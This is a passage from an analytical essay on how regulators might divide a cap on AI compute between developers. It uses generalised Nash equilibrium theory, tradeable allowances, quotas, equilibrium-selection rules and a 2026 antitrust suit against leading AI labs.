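allowances = the company's output × a benchmark × an assistance factor.

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an operation should need. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body could lower it for companies that use dirty energy or behave monopolistically. A company that uses less power per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over, which it can sell or save for later years. A company that exceeds its allowances pays a heavy penalty. The allowances are free because the authors expect companies would move abroad if they had to buy them.

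In their model, a company that performs x operations has a payoff of −x^(−k) − ax. The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as x grows, and a is the cost of an operation. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If it can buy or sell allowances at a price b for each operation, the best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

The second amount is smaller whenever b is positive, so Bornstein and Bedi say the system provably reduces computation. For example, with k = 1 and a = 0.01, a price of 0.03 would cut use from 10 units to 5.

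The proof takes the price as given, but a permit system has to create it. If several identical companies each received allowances for 10 units, none would need to buy, the price would be zero, and all would still use 10. The price would reach 0.03 only if the governing body issued each company allowances for just 5 units. Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company with enough allowances can be better off under the scheme than without it. A seller can gain this way, but the companies cannot all be sellers. If the identical companies each used 5 units, none would sell, and each company's payoff would fall from −0.20 to −0.25.

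A more serious problem is that the allowances grow with output. Bornstein and Bedi say that each company could keep its level of output "irrespective of other companies". The total would be fixed within a year, but if all companies doubled their operations, later allowances would double too, unless the benchmark fell. A company exactly at the benchmark, with an assistance factor of 1, would use up one operation's worth of allowances for each extra operation and earn about the same amount back later. It would therefore have much less reason to cut its use than in the model, where the allowance is fixed. It would still be rewarded for using less power per operation, so the scheme would probably do more to improve efficiency than to limit compute.

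Startups could reasonably hope to earn money by selling allowances, but they would have few to sell because their output is small. Their best customers might also be the leading developers they are trying to challenge. In the example with foreclosure, B gained from selling to A but ended with 15 units of compute instead of 50. A lower assistance factor for A would not prevent this, because in Bornstein and Bedi's model a company's allowance affects only its income, not how much it computes.

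### Fixed quotas

A fixed quota is a private limit, in effect a permit that its holder can't sell. It settles the division in advance, and no developer can change that by bargaining, misreporting its demand or buying out a rival. Quotas can also reach some equilibria that charges can't. Nabetani and colleagues give an example with a curved limit, x_1² + x_2² ≤ 1, in which one player has nothing and would like more. A charge proportional to x_1² costs almost nothing when x_1 is very small, so no rate can keep that player at zero, but a quota of zero can.

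The cost is misallocation. If A's quota is q and B's is 100 − q, the sum of their payoffs falls below its maximum by

2(q − 75)².

A quota that is 5 units off loses only 50 points, whereas an equal split, which is 25 units off, loses 1,250. The regulator could come close to the best division by cutting every developer's past use by the same proportion, which Bornstein and Bedi call grandfathering. The developers used 100 and 50 units before the cap, so a one-third cut would give them 66.7 and 33.3 and lose about 139 points. But if the developers expected this rule, they would increase their use before the regulator measured it. The quotas would also become outdated as demand changed, and a new developer would have no quota.

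These losses include only the developers' own payoffs. An equal quota better serves a regulator mainly concerned with the size of the largest developer, because it limits A to 50 units. If the developers could trade the same allowances, A would have 75, or 85 if it also wanted to hold B back.

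## Other ways to predict which equilibrium is reached

If a regulator sets only a cap of 100 units, with no charges, permits or quotas, it has to predict how developers A and B will reach one of the equilibria, in which A has between 50 and 100 units. Theorists have proposed many rules for this. Some describe a process, such as firms claiming units in turn, and others describe a compromise or a custom. The rules give widely different predictions for A and B, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how firms behave.

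### Who claims first

If the developers claim units in turn, the order decides the division, as described earlier. A gets 100 and B gets 0 if A goes first, and each gets 50 if B goes first. This prediction doesn't depend on comparing the firms' payoffs, so doubling A's payoff numbers would not change it. It does assume that the first firm can commit to its claim, for example by signing data-centre leases that it could not easily cancel.

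A regulator that thought either order equally likely would expect A to have 75 units on average, which matches the variational equilibrium (VE). But A would have either 100 or 50 units, so a regulator that planned for 75 would be planning for a case that can't happen.

The order matters less when claims are small. Suppose a public register accepts claims of ten units at a time and the developers take turns. After five claims each, both have 50 units and the cap is full. If A can build data centres three times as fast as B, and so makes three claims before each of B's, A ends up with 80 units and B with 20.

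Moving first is a disadvantage if the developers already use more than the cap allows. Suppose developers A and B are using 100 and 50 units when the regulator imposes a cap of 100. If A responds first, it cuts its use to 50, and B doesn't have to cut anything. If B responds first, it has to cut to zero, and A keeps its 100. Each developer therefore gains by waiting for the other, and both might wait until the regulator intervenes. A cap on compute that developers already own would need a default rule for cutbacks, and that rule would probably determine how the cap is divided.

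### Where best responses stop

A common defence of the ordinary Nash equilibrium is that firms will find it by repeatedly adjusting to one another. Under a shared cap, this adjustment stops at an equilibrium, but the starting point and the order of moves help to determine which one. Suppose that A has 40 units, B has 30, and they take turns choosing their best responses. If A moves first, it takes the 30 units left under the cap, and the process stops with A at 70 and B at 30. If B moves first, it takes 20 units, A takes the last ten, and they finish with 50 each.

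Successive best responses stop at whichever equilibrium they reach first. To forecast it, the regulator needs to know how much each developer has now and how quickly each can expand.

The predicted split is more moderate if firms expand gradually. Suppose that each developer starts from zero and every month closes a tenth of the gap between what it has and what it wants. After one month A has 10 units and B has 5, and after two months they have 19 and 9.5. A always has twice as much as B, so when they reach the cap during the eleventh month, A has 66.7 and B has 33.3. If they started from 40 and 30 and expanded at the same rate, they would finish at 62.5 and 37.5.

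### Adjusting a common price

A coordinator could guide the developers with a common price, using the same trial and error as a regulator that sets a uniform charge. It raises the price as long as they want more than the cap between them. At a price of p points, they want 150 − p units. If the coordinator changes the price by s points for each unit of excess demand, the next price is

p + s(50 − p).

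With s = ½, the price rises from 0 to 25, then 37.5, then 43.75, and approaches 50, the shadow price at the VE. With s = 2, it alternates between 0 and 100 indefinitely. The coordinator therefore has to know roughly how strongly demand responds to the price.

The process leads to the VE because both developers face the same price. Suppose instead that each has its own price, with A's starting at 0 and B's at 40, and the coordinator raises both by the same amount until the excess disappears. The prices stop at 30 and 70, which gives A 85 units and B 15. This allocation is a GNE but not a VE, and the starting prices determined it.

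*Distributed Forward–Backward algorithms for stochastic generalized Nash equilibrium seeking* (Franci and Grammatico, 2020) presents a method that needs no central price. Each firm keeps its own estimate of the shadow price, compares it with its neighbours' estimates in a communication network, and adjusts it until all the firms' estimates agree. The method finds VEs because it brings the estimates into agreement. It also handles firms' uncertainty about their own costs by averaging over a growing number of random samples.

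To prove that the process settles, Franci and Grammatico assume a condition called cocoercivity. It requires some positive number β for which

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ β‖F(x) − F(y)‖²,

where F again lists the marginal payoffs with their signs reversed. (They need this only when one of the two points is a solution.) The condition stops the adjustments from circling endlessly, provided that the steps are small enough. A and B satisfy it with β = ½.

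In this method, each firm keeps its payoff function and private limits to itself. It has to share its price estimate and an auxiliary number that helps the estimates converge, as well as its planned use with any firm whose payoff that use affects. This could still reveal a lot. For example, if A wants 100 units at a price of 0 and 75 at a price of 50, anyone who sees both answers and knows that A's demand is a straight line can work out the rest of the line.

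The firms must also behave as if they were paying the price. An engineer can program a network of devices to do this, but a developer that is never billed would do better to ignore the price and claim 100 units. A developer that is billed has a reason to understate its demand to keep the price low.

Konnov (2020), in *Decomposable Penalty Method for Generalized Game Problems with Joint Constraints*, argues that a GNE needs a reasonable mechanism for reaching it, and suggests dividing the joint limit into shares. The firms then play a series of ordinary Nash games, and a higher-level calculation revises the shares. With shares of 50 each, for example, another unit would be worth 100 points to A and nothing to B. A coordinator that kept moving units to the developer with the higher value would stop when A had 75 and B had 25. But if the coordinator relied on the developers to report these values,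 both would exaggerate, because reporting a higher value would bring more units at no cost.

### Equilibria that both firms prefer

Firms might avoid an equilibrium if another one is better for all of them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this idea, called payoff dominance, in their 1988 theory of how players choose among equilibria. Beck and Stein (2022), in *Semi-infinite models for equilibrium selection*, extend it to games with shared constraints. Often no equilibrium is best for everyone, so they look instead for equilibria that no other equilibrium dominates.

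Payoff dominance doesn't rule out any of the equilibria for A and B, because any move along the cap that helps one of them hurts the other. It is more useful in the arms race described earlier, in which each developer wants 1.5 times what its rival has, minus 10 units. If each developer's payoff is minus the square of the gap between what it has and what it wants, both get 0 at 20 units each, −100 at zero and −225 at 50 units each. Payoff dominance therefore selects 20 units each, a total of only 40 under a cap of 100.

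However, best responses lead away from that equilibrium. If A used 22 units, B would want 23, then A would want 24.5, and both would keep expanding until they reached the cap. If A used 18 units, B would want 17, then A would want 15.5, and both would shrink to zero. To stay at 20 and 20, the developers would have to coordinate and trust each other not to deviate. For rivals that rarely talk, the adjustment argument seems more reliable, although it leaves the regulator unsure whether the total will be 0 or 100.

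The preference for undominated equilibria can also count against the VE. In the electricity-market model mentioned earlier, Nabetani and colleagues compared the VE with the 66 equilibria they found. The second firm earned the same in all of them, while the first earned more than at the VE in 45 and less in 20.

### Compromise and custom

A tracing procedure models firms that gradually work towards a compromise. Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1975 for ordinary games, and it can be adapted to a shared cap:

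1. Find each firm's favourite amount, which it would choose if it could dictate what everyone did. This is 100 units for A and 50 for B.
2. Find each firm's best response to the other's favourite. A responds to 50 with 50, and B responds to 100 with 0.
3. Let each firm respond to a blend of the other's favourite and its current amount, and gradually shift the weight from the favourite to the current amount.

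If t is the weight on the current amounts, the two responses are

x_A = 100 − 50(1 − t) − t·x_B and x_B = 100 − 100(1 − t) − t·x_A.

For any t below 1, these have a single solution:

x_A = 50(1 + 2t)/(1 + t) and x_B = 50t/(1 + t).

As t rises from 0 to 1, A's share rises from 50 units to 75 and B's from 0 to 25. A starts with the 50 units that B doesn't want, and the procedure then splits the disputed 50 evenly.

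*A best-response approach for equilibrium selection in two-player generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Dreves, 2019) also selects an equilibrium by a sequence of responses. Its model solves a separate optimisation problem for each player at each of a finite number of time steps. If t rose in ten equal steps, and A and B responded at each step to the other's previous amount, they would finish at about 75.6 and 25.6, slightly over the cap. Smaller steps would bring them closer to 75 and 25.

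The tracing procedure agrees with the VE here, but only because A's and B's payoffs curve at the same rate and the cap is not too tight. Doubling A's payoff moves the VE to 83.3 for A and 16.7 for B, but doesn't change the tracing procedure's result, because the procedure uses only best responses. Under a cap of 60, A's favourite falls to 60 and B's stays at 50, so the procedure ends at 35 for A and 25 for B, whereas the VE is 55 and 5. A regulator worried that a strict cap would drive out the smaller developer would reach different conclusions depending on which rule they used.

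The procedure assumes that each firm knows the other's favourite, so each has a reason to mislead the other. If B convinced A that it wanted 100 units, the procedure would end at 50 and 50, and B would get all the units it actually wanted.

Another approach narrows the range of equilibria without choosing a single one. Fukushima (2008), in *Restricted Generalized Nash Equilibria and Controlled Penalty Algorithm*, defines a restricted GNE for games with shared constraints and gives a penalty method for computing one. The restriction applies to the firms' shadow prices, but it can be looser than the exact ratios of a normalised equilibrium. For example, if neither developer's shadow price could be more than twice the other's, A would have between 66.7 and 83.3 units. One reason to expect such a restriction is that a larger gap would tempt the developers into side deals, such as A commissioning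 work from B.

Firms may also settle on a division simply because each expects the other to expect it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a division a focal point, and an equal split is the obvious candidate. An equal split requires no knowledge of payoffs, but it is not always an equilibrium. At a cap of 120, it would give each firm 60 units, but B wants only 50. If A took the other ten, A would have 70 and B would have 50.

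Dividing the cap in proportion to demand gives each developer two-thirds of what it wants, which is 66.7 units for A and 33.3 for B. In this example, this division is an equilibrium at every binding cap. But it is hard to agree on how to measure demand. Current compute, last year's use and planned spending would give different shares, and each developer would favour the measure that gave it the largest share.

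### Choosing the best equilibrium on a stated criterion

A game can have several VEs. For example, if A and B each earn one point for every unit, every division of the cap is a VE. Someone could then choose the VE that scores best on a criterion such as the size of the largest developer. *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection* (Benenati, Ananduta and Grammatico, 2023) does this with Tikhonov's method, which adds a small term to a problem to give it a unique solution.

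Suppose the criterion is to minimise ½(x_A² + x_B²), which favours even splits. The method subtracts a small multiple γ of the criterion's slope from each developer's marginal payoff. The marginal payoffs become

1 − γx_A and 1 − γx_B,

and they are equal only when the amounts are equal. Any positive γ below 0.02 therefore selects 50 and 50. In general the method solves a series of such problems, usually with smaller and smaller γ, and adds another term that keeps each solution close to the last. A coordinator calculates the criterion's slopes, sends each firm its own and decides when to stop each round of calculations, while the firms exchange their amounts and price estimates with their neighbours.

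The original example has only one VE, so this method would return 75 and 25 whatever criterion the regulator stated. It could not return 50 and 50, which is a GNE but not a VE.

*Improved guarantees for optimal Nash equilibrium seeking and bilevel variational inequalities* (Samadi and Yousefian, 2024) lists several criteria for choosing an equilibrium, including the average cost to the players and the cost to the player who does worst. Among all the GNEs of A and B, the best on both of these criteria gives 75 units to A and 25 to B. If A's payoff doubled, the best equilibrium would give A 83.3 units on the first criterion and 79.3 on the second. Samadi and Yousefian also compute the worst equilibrium on a criterion, which is generally harder than computing the best because the problem is no longer convex.

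These methods prescribe an outcome rather than forecast one, since a regulator's preference for a division is no evidence that A and B will choose it.

The table collects the answers for two caps.

| Rule | What it assumes | A and B under a cap of 100 | A and B under a cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claims first | A can commit itself before B acts | 100 and 0 | 60 and 0 |
| B claims first | B can commit itself before A acts | 50 and 50 | 10 and 50 |
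| Gradual expansion from zero | Both close the gap to what they want at the same rate | 66.7 and 33.3 | 40 and 20 |
| Common price | Both pay the price and take it as given | 75 and 25 | 55 and 5 |
| Tracing procedure | Each knows the other's favourite and adjusts gradually | 75 and 25 | 35 and 25 |
| Restricted GNE | Neither shadow price is more than twice the other | 66.7 to 83.3 for A | 40 to 60 for A |
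| Undominated equilibria | The firms avoid outcomes that waste a possible gain | 50 to 100 for A | 10 to 60 for A |
| Equal division | Both expect an even split | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 |
| Division by demand | Both accept one measure of demand | 66.7 and 33.3 | 40 and 20 |
| Best VE on a criterion | A coordinator can direct the firms | 75 and 25 | 55 and 5 |

Three of the rules give 75 and 25 under a cap of 100, but their agreement is weak evidence for that split. Two of them are designed to find the VE, and the tracing procedure gives a different answer under the tighter cap. The rules based on who claims first and how fast each firm expands use the facts that a regulator could most easily check, such as construction schedules and chip orders.

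### Mapping the equilibria instead of choosing

A regulator that distrusts all of these rules can try to find the whole set of equilibria. It could use the price-directed method of Nabetani and colleagues, which attaches notional prices to the capped resource. Their resource-directed method instead splits the cap into a private limit for each firm, solves the resulting ordinary game, and repeats this for many splits. A result counts as a GNE if every firm uses its full limit or if none does. For example, the result counts when A has a limit of 60 and B has a limit of 40, because both use their full limits. If the limits are swapped, A uses all 40 of its units but B uses only 50 of its 60, so the method discards the result.

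Nabetani and colleagues tried both methods on three models, with prices and limits spaced on a regular grid.

| Model | Method | Problems solved | Different equilibria found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, one cap | Price-directed | 458 | 13 | Under 1 second |
| Two players, one cap | Resource-directed | 256 | 19 | Under half a second |
| River-basin pollution | Price-directed | 3,613 | 113 | 6–7 seconds |
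| River-basin pollution | Resource-directed | 44,100 | 105 | About 76 seconds |
| Electricity market | Price-directed | 12,699 | 66 | About 49 seconds |
| Electricity market | Resource-directed | 15,625 | 0 | Not given |

Patrick Harker's two-player model shows why mapping the equilibria can be worth the trouble. Each player may take up to 10 units, and together they may take up to 15. The VE is 5 and 9, a total of 14, but every division of the full 15 units from 9 and 6 to 10 and 5 is also a GNE. A regulator that computed only the VE would miss these and conclude that the cap has no effect. Moving from the VE to 9 and 6 raises the first player's earnings from 25 to 81 and lowers the second's from 81 to 42.

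Without the cap, 5 and 9 would be the only equilibrium. At 9 and 6, the second player would like 6.5 units. If it could take them, the first player would cut back to about 8.3, which would let the second expand further, and the pair would move back towards 5 and 9. The cap prevents the second player's initial increase from 6 to 6.5, so this process never starts. A cap set slightly above what firms would use anyway can therefore change the outcome.

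In the river-basin model, the price-directed method found equilibria mostly along two edges of the set, while those found by the resource-directed method were more evenly spread. How many equilibria a method finds in a region therefore reflects how the method searches, and a regulator should not treat it as the probability that firms will end up there. The resource-directed method found no equilibria in the electricity model. Nabetani and colleagues suspect that the equilibria there lie mainly on thin parts of the permitted set, which a grid of limits can easily miss.

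Later work tries to describe the whole set of equilibria. *On describing the solution sets of generalized Nash games with shared constraints* (Cojocaru, Wild and Small, 2018) develops a computational method for applied problems. *Computing all solutions of linear generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Dreves, 2017) computes every equilibrium in finite time if all payoffs and constraints are linear, and reports that the method is effective for small problems. An industry of five developers that each earn a constant profit per unit would probably be small enough. *A parametrized variational inequality approach to track the solution set* extends the description of the set to firms whose constraints differ, by approximating those constraints with one shared "umbrella" constraint. This could help if developers faced different rules or measured compute differently.

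For A and B, a complete map only confirms the range from 50 to 100. The regulator then knows every division it might face but still has to set the cap.

### Agreements between the developers

A and B could also negotiate. If they could pay each other and cared only about their own compute, they would have good reason to settle on 75 and 25, because that split gives them the largest total payoff. But in the United States, competitors that agree on how much each will produce usually break antitrust law, and a recent lawsuit challenges a much looser understanding.

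On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs call this a public agreement to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

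The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object if a company slows down on its own, asks the government for regulation or seeks an antitrust exemption. The court may reject these allegations. But an agreement that gave A 75 units and B 25 would be easier to challenge than a few public statements, because it would set a quantity for each competitor.

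A legal cap would weaken part of the plaintiffs' argument. They say the harm comes from slower progress than competition would produce, but a binding cap would limit the total however the developers divided it. A private agreement could still harm customers if it shut out a smaller rival or held the total below the cap. In the arms race described earlier, for example, an agreement to stay at 20 units each would leave 60 units unused.

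An antitrust exemption could make negotiation safer, but a broad one looks unlikely. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would hardly cover a bargain over compute. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

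Antitrust law could also affect the adjustment procedures. In Franci and Grammatico's method, firms exchange price estimates and sometimes planned amounts, and rivals that did this directly would risk being accused of collusion. A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting each developer's answers in confidence and publishing only the price. It could also hear the developers separately and impose a division under its own legal authority, but it would then be setting quotas.

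If the law gives neither an exemption nor a procedure of this kind, a regulator shouldn't count on A and B to reach 75 and 25 by bargaining. Cautious lawyers would probably tell them not to discuss the division. Each would then claim or build what it could before the cap filled, which favours the developer that can move faster.

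## How the regulator chooses the limit when the division is uncertain

Suppose the regulator wants the highest cap that keeps developer A at or below 70 units. If it expects A and B to reach the equilibrium it likes best, it can set the cap at 120. If it expects the variational equilibrium (VE), it has to set the cap at 90, and if it wants to keep A within the limit at every equilibrium, it has to set the cap at 70. The regulator knows both developers' payoffs exactly in all three cases, so the caps differ only because of its forecast of how the developers will divide the cap.

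### Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts

The regulator's problem has two levels. The regulator first chooses a cap C to minimise its loss J(C, x), and the developers then settle on a division x in E(C), the set of generalised Nash equilibria (GNEs) under that cap. If E(C) contains many divisions, the same cap can lead to different losses, and the regulator has to decide which one to use when comparing caps.

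An optimistic regulator counts the smallest loss and a pessimistic one counts the largest. Chaipunya and colleagues define a value function for each, which in the notation used here are

J_opt(C) = the minimum of J(C, x) over all x in E(C),

J_pes(C) = the maximum of J(C, x) over all x in E(C).

A regulator that expects the VE minimises J(C, v(C)) instead, where v(C) is the VE under the cap C.

Targets such as "A must have no more than 70 units" work in a similar way. Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, require an optimistic leader to find one equilibrium that meets its target, and a pessimistic leader to ensure that every equilibrium does. The pessimistic leader must also choose a rule under which at least one equilibrium exists. Otherwise it could meet any target by choosing a rule with no equilibria,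 because none would miss it.

The VE is one of the GNEs, so a cap that meets the target at every GNE also meets it at the VE, and a cap that meets it at the VE meets it at one or more GNEs. The highest pessimistic cap therefore can't be above the highest VE-based cap, which can't be above the highest optimistic cap.

### Keeping A at or below 70 units

For caps between 50 and 150 units, A has least when B gets all the 50 units it wants, which leaves A with C − 50. A has most when it takes the whole cap or the 100 units it wants, whichever is smaller. At the VE it has (C + 50)/2. Setting each amount equal to 70 gives the three answers:

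- Optimistic: C − 50 = 70, so C = 120.
- VE: (C + 50)/2 = 70, so C = 90.
- Pessimistic: C = 70.

| Cap | Forecast that leads to it | A's smallest amount | A's amount at the VE | A's largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Optimistic | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| 90 | VE | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| 70 | Pessimistic | 20 | 60 | 70 |

With a cap of 120, the regulator meets its target at only one equilibrium, where A has 70 units and B has 50. At every other equilibrium, A has too much. A cap of 70 guarantees that the regulator meets its target, but it reduces total compute by 50 units. If the developers reached the VE under that cap, A would have 10 units fewer than the regulator was willing to allow.

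The pessimistic answer also requires the least information. A can't use more than the total, so a cap of 70 keeps A to 70 units whatever either developer wants. The other two answers depend on B's demand. If B wants b units, the optimistic answer is 70 + b and the VE-based answer is 40 + b. With b = 30, these are 100 and 70, so the VE-based cap is no higher than the pessimistic one. If the regulator used the VE-based answer and believed B wanted 50 units when B wanted only 30, it would set the cap at 90, and A would use 80 units even if the developers reached the VE.

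A pessimistic regulator can set a looser cap than an optimistic one when it has to trade one aim against another. Suppose a regulator loses one point for every unit by which the cap falls short of 150, and 2.5 points for every unit that A has above 70. The best cap is still 120 on the optimistic forecast, with a loss of 30, and 90 on the VE-based forecast, with a loss of 60. On the pessimistic forecast, the loss is 80 with a cap of 70 but only 75 with a cap of 150. At any cap of 100 or more, A has 100 units in the worst case, so tightening the cap from 150 to 100 does not reduce A's worst-case share. The pessimistic regulator would therefore set the cap at 150, which restricts nobody. If the penalty rose from 2.5 to 3 points, it would switch to 70.

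### Choosing a forecast

Optimism is easier to defend when the regulator faces a single firm, because a firm with several equally good choices loses nothing by picking the one the regulator prefers. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out that this reasoning doesn't extend to several followers, because different equilibria can give them different payoffs. Under a cap of 120, the regulator's preferred equilibrium is the worst one for A, so A has an incentive to claim more than 70 units before B claims its 50.

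In *Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints*, Ghosh and Reddy (2026) study a leader and one follower over several periods. They call the worst-case forecast well defined but conservative, and follow a common convention of considering only leader choices that produce exactly one response. Under this convention, a regulator of A and B could choose only a cap of zero or a cap of 150 or more, which would have no effect.

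A regulator could also mix the two forecasts. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic cases, in which the weight θ is the probability that the follower cooperates. For caps from 50 to 100, the average forecast of A's amount is

θ(C − 50) + (1 − θ)C = C − 50θ.

If θ is ½, the highest cap that keeps this average at 70 is 95. But A could then have anywhere from 45 to 95 units, so the average is a poor guide to how badly the cap might fail.

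Limiting the probability that A exceeds 70 may be more useful. If every division in the range were equally likely, a cap of 75 would keep that probability at 10%. If instead each developer were equally likely to claim first, and the first took all it wanted, the probability would be 50% for any cap above 70 and up to 120. A regulator that would accept at most 10% would then have to lower the cap to 70.

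If the followers do reach an equilibrium at random, planning only for the best or the worst one can be a serious mistake. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an example in which a leader has three policies, each followed by one of three equally likely equilibria. With numbers in place of the paper's symbols, the leader's payoff is 300, 0 or −300 under the first policy, always 0 under the second, and 297, 297 or −3 under the third. A leader who plans for the best equilibrium chooses the first policy, and one who plans for the worst chooses the second. Both policies average 0, while the third averages 197, and larger numbers can make this gap arbitrarily large.

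Wang and colleagues also give a method for improving the leader's policy step by step under any rule for selecting equilibria, including a random one, but the user has to supply the rule. One such rule is the gradual expansion described earlier, in which both developers start from zero and close the same fraction of their remaining gap each month. Under that rule, A would end with two-thirds of the cap, and the answer to the regulator's problem would be 105.

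According to *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the ideas of an optimistic and a pessimistic leader become inconsistent when there are several leaders, as when more than one regulator sets limits. For example, California and a federal agency couldn't both be right if California counted on A leaving room for B and the agency counted on B leaving room for A.

Without good evidence about how the developers will behave, the regulator should probably publish a range for each cap it is considering. For a cap of 90, it could say that A would have between 40 and 90 units, and about 70 if something made the shadow prices equal. Lawmakers could then decide whether 90 units for A would be dangerous or merely disappointing, since only danger would clearly justify a cap of 70.

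### Adding a private limit

The regulator can avoid much of this choice by adding a private limit alongside the shared cap. Suppose no developer may use more than 70 units. This rule doesn't affect B, which wants only 50, but it removes every equilibrium in which A uses more than 70.

| Shared cap | A's range with the shared cap alone | A's range with a 70-unit private limit as well |
|---|---|---|
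| 70 | 20 to 70 | 20 to 70 |
| 90 | 40 to 90 | 40 to 70 |
| 100 | 50 to 100 | 50 to 70 |
| 120 | 70 to 100 | 70 |

The regulator can now set the shared cap at 120 and still be sure of meeting its target. The only equilibrium gives A 70 units and B 50, so even a pessimistic regulator can allow 50 more units in total than it could with the shared cap alone. Raising the shared cap above 120 would change nothing, because the developers would not use the extra units.

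If the regulator cared only about A's size, it could therefore drop the shared cap and keep the private limit. The shared cap is useful when the total matters too. With a cap of 100 and a private limit of 70, the regulator knows that the total will be 100 and that A will have between 50 and 70. Lowering the private limit narrows this range further. At a private limit of 50, only an even split is possible, and the two limits amount to fixed quotas.

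A uniform charge of 60 points a unit, combined with a cap of 90, would also hold A to 70 units but leave B with only 20. The private limit leaves B with all 50 and doesn't require the regulator to know anyone's payoff. As with a rising schedule of charges, the regulator would have to count affiliated companies together. The limit should also apply to every developer, not to A by name, so that it still works if B overtakes A.

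### How much value a bad division can waste

A regulator may also care how much value the developers get from the compute it allows. Kulkarni measures this by efficiency, which is the sum of the firms' payoffs at an equilibrium divided by the largest sum any permitted division could give. He assumes that each firm's payoff is concave, rises with the firm's own amount and is not negative when no firm has anything. He also assumes that the sum of the payoffs is concave and never falls when a firm gets more.

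Across this class of games, the best-case efficiency is 1 for both GNEs and VEs, and the worst-case efficiency is 0 for both. A two-firm version of Kulkarni's example shows how a VE can be very inefficient. Suppose firm 1 earns 0.01 per unit it uses. Firm 2 earns 0.02 per unit it uses, and also gains 1 for every unit firm 1 uses, perhaps because firm 1 publishes its research. Firm 2 earns more from its own use than firm 1 earns from its own, so the VE gives firm 2 the whole cap, for a total of 0.02 per unit. Giving the cap to firm 1 would produce 1.01 per unit. The VE therefore achieves about 2% of the possible value, and smaller private earnings would bring this closer to zero.

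If each firm's payoff depends only on its own share, every VE is efficient, because it also maximises the sum of the payoffs. A GNE can still be arbitrarily inefficient. Suppose one firm earns 1 per unit and another earns 0.05, however many units each uses. Both always want more, so every division of the full cap is a GNE, including the one that gives everything to the second firm. That division is 5% efficient, and efficiency would be even lower if the second firm earned less per unit. Kulkarni thinks this makes the GNE unattractive as a solution concept for dividing a resource. It gives a regulator a reason to prefer the VE, but doesn't show that the firms will reach it.

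These worst cases occur only when firms value the resource very differently. Kulkarni shows that if one more unit always adds between α and β to the total payoff, whichever firm gets it, every GNE has an efficiency of at least α/β. For example, if the extra unit were always worth between $40 and $100, even the worst GNE would achieve at least 40% of the possible value.

For A and B, the efficiency loss is moderate and depends on the cap. If we measure each developer's payoff as its gain over having no compute, A's 75 units are worth 9,375 points and B's 25 are worth 1,875. On this measure, every GNE is at least 96% efficient under a cap of 120, 83% under 90 and 66% under 70. The strict cap of 70, which protects the regulator against a large A, therefore also allows the most waste. The least efficient division under it gives A 20 units and B 50, which a regulator worried about A's size might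 welcome.

Kulkarni's remedy is the reserve price mentioned earlier, which works as a toll on every unit. Suppose three developers earn a constant $100, $60 and $5 per unit. With no toll, the third could end up with the whole cap, for an efficiency of 5%. A toll of $50 removes the third developer, and the worst GNE then gives the whole cap to the second, for an efficiency of 60%. When earnings per unit are constant, Kulkarni guarantees an efficiency of at least the toll divided by the highest earnings per unit, which is 50% here. A toll of $70 would remove the second developer too and raise the efficiency to 100%.

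At $100 or more, though, the guarantee disappears, because no developer would gain anything by using the resource. The regulator therefore needs a rough idea of the highest value any developer places on a unit. Kulkarni adds that the toll could be a physical inconvenience, such as a delay, instead of a payment. His measure of efficiency leaves out the toll, which is reasonable for money the government collects and can spend. But a delay that cost the second developer $50 a unit would destroy most of the $60 it earned.

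### Caps at which the equilibria change abruptly

In the two-developer example, the ends of A's range move smoothly as the regulator moves the cap, but in other cases they can jump. In the arms race described earlier, each developer wants one and a half times what its rival has, less 10 units. If the cap is below 40 units, the only equilibrium is zero for both. At 40, a second equilibrium appears, with 20 units each. Above 40, that equilibrium remains, and there are others in which the developers use the whole cap.

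Now suppose the regulator wants the highest cap at which neither developer could end up with more than 10 units. A cap of 39 works, and so do 39.9 and 39.99, but 40 doesn't. The pessimistic problem therefore has no solution, because there is no highest cap that works. The regulator could choose 39.9 and lose almost nothing according to its model. In practice it should stay much further from 40, because a small error in its estimate of the payoffs could put the true threshold below the cap, and the worst-case total would then jump from zero to nearly 40.

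Mathematicians describe this with two kinds of continuity. The set of equilibria E(C) is upper semicontinuous at a cap if slightly different caps have no equilibria far from the ones at that cap. It is lower semicontinuous if every equilibrium at that cap still has one close to it when the cap changes slightly. In the arms race, E(C) is upper but not lower semicontinuous at 40, because no equilibrium remains near 20 and 20 once the cap falls below 40. A pessimistic regulator needs lower semicontinuity to be sure that if caps ever closer to some limit avoid a bad equilibrium, the limit itself avoids it too.

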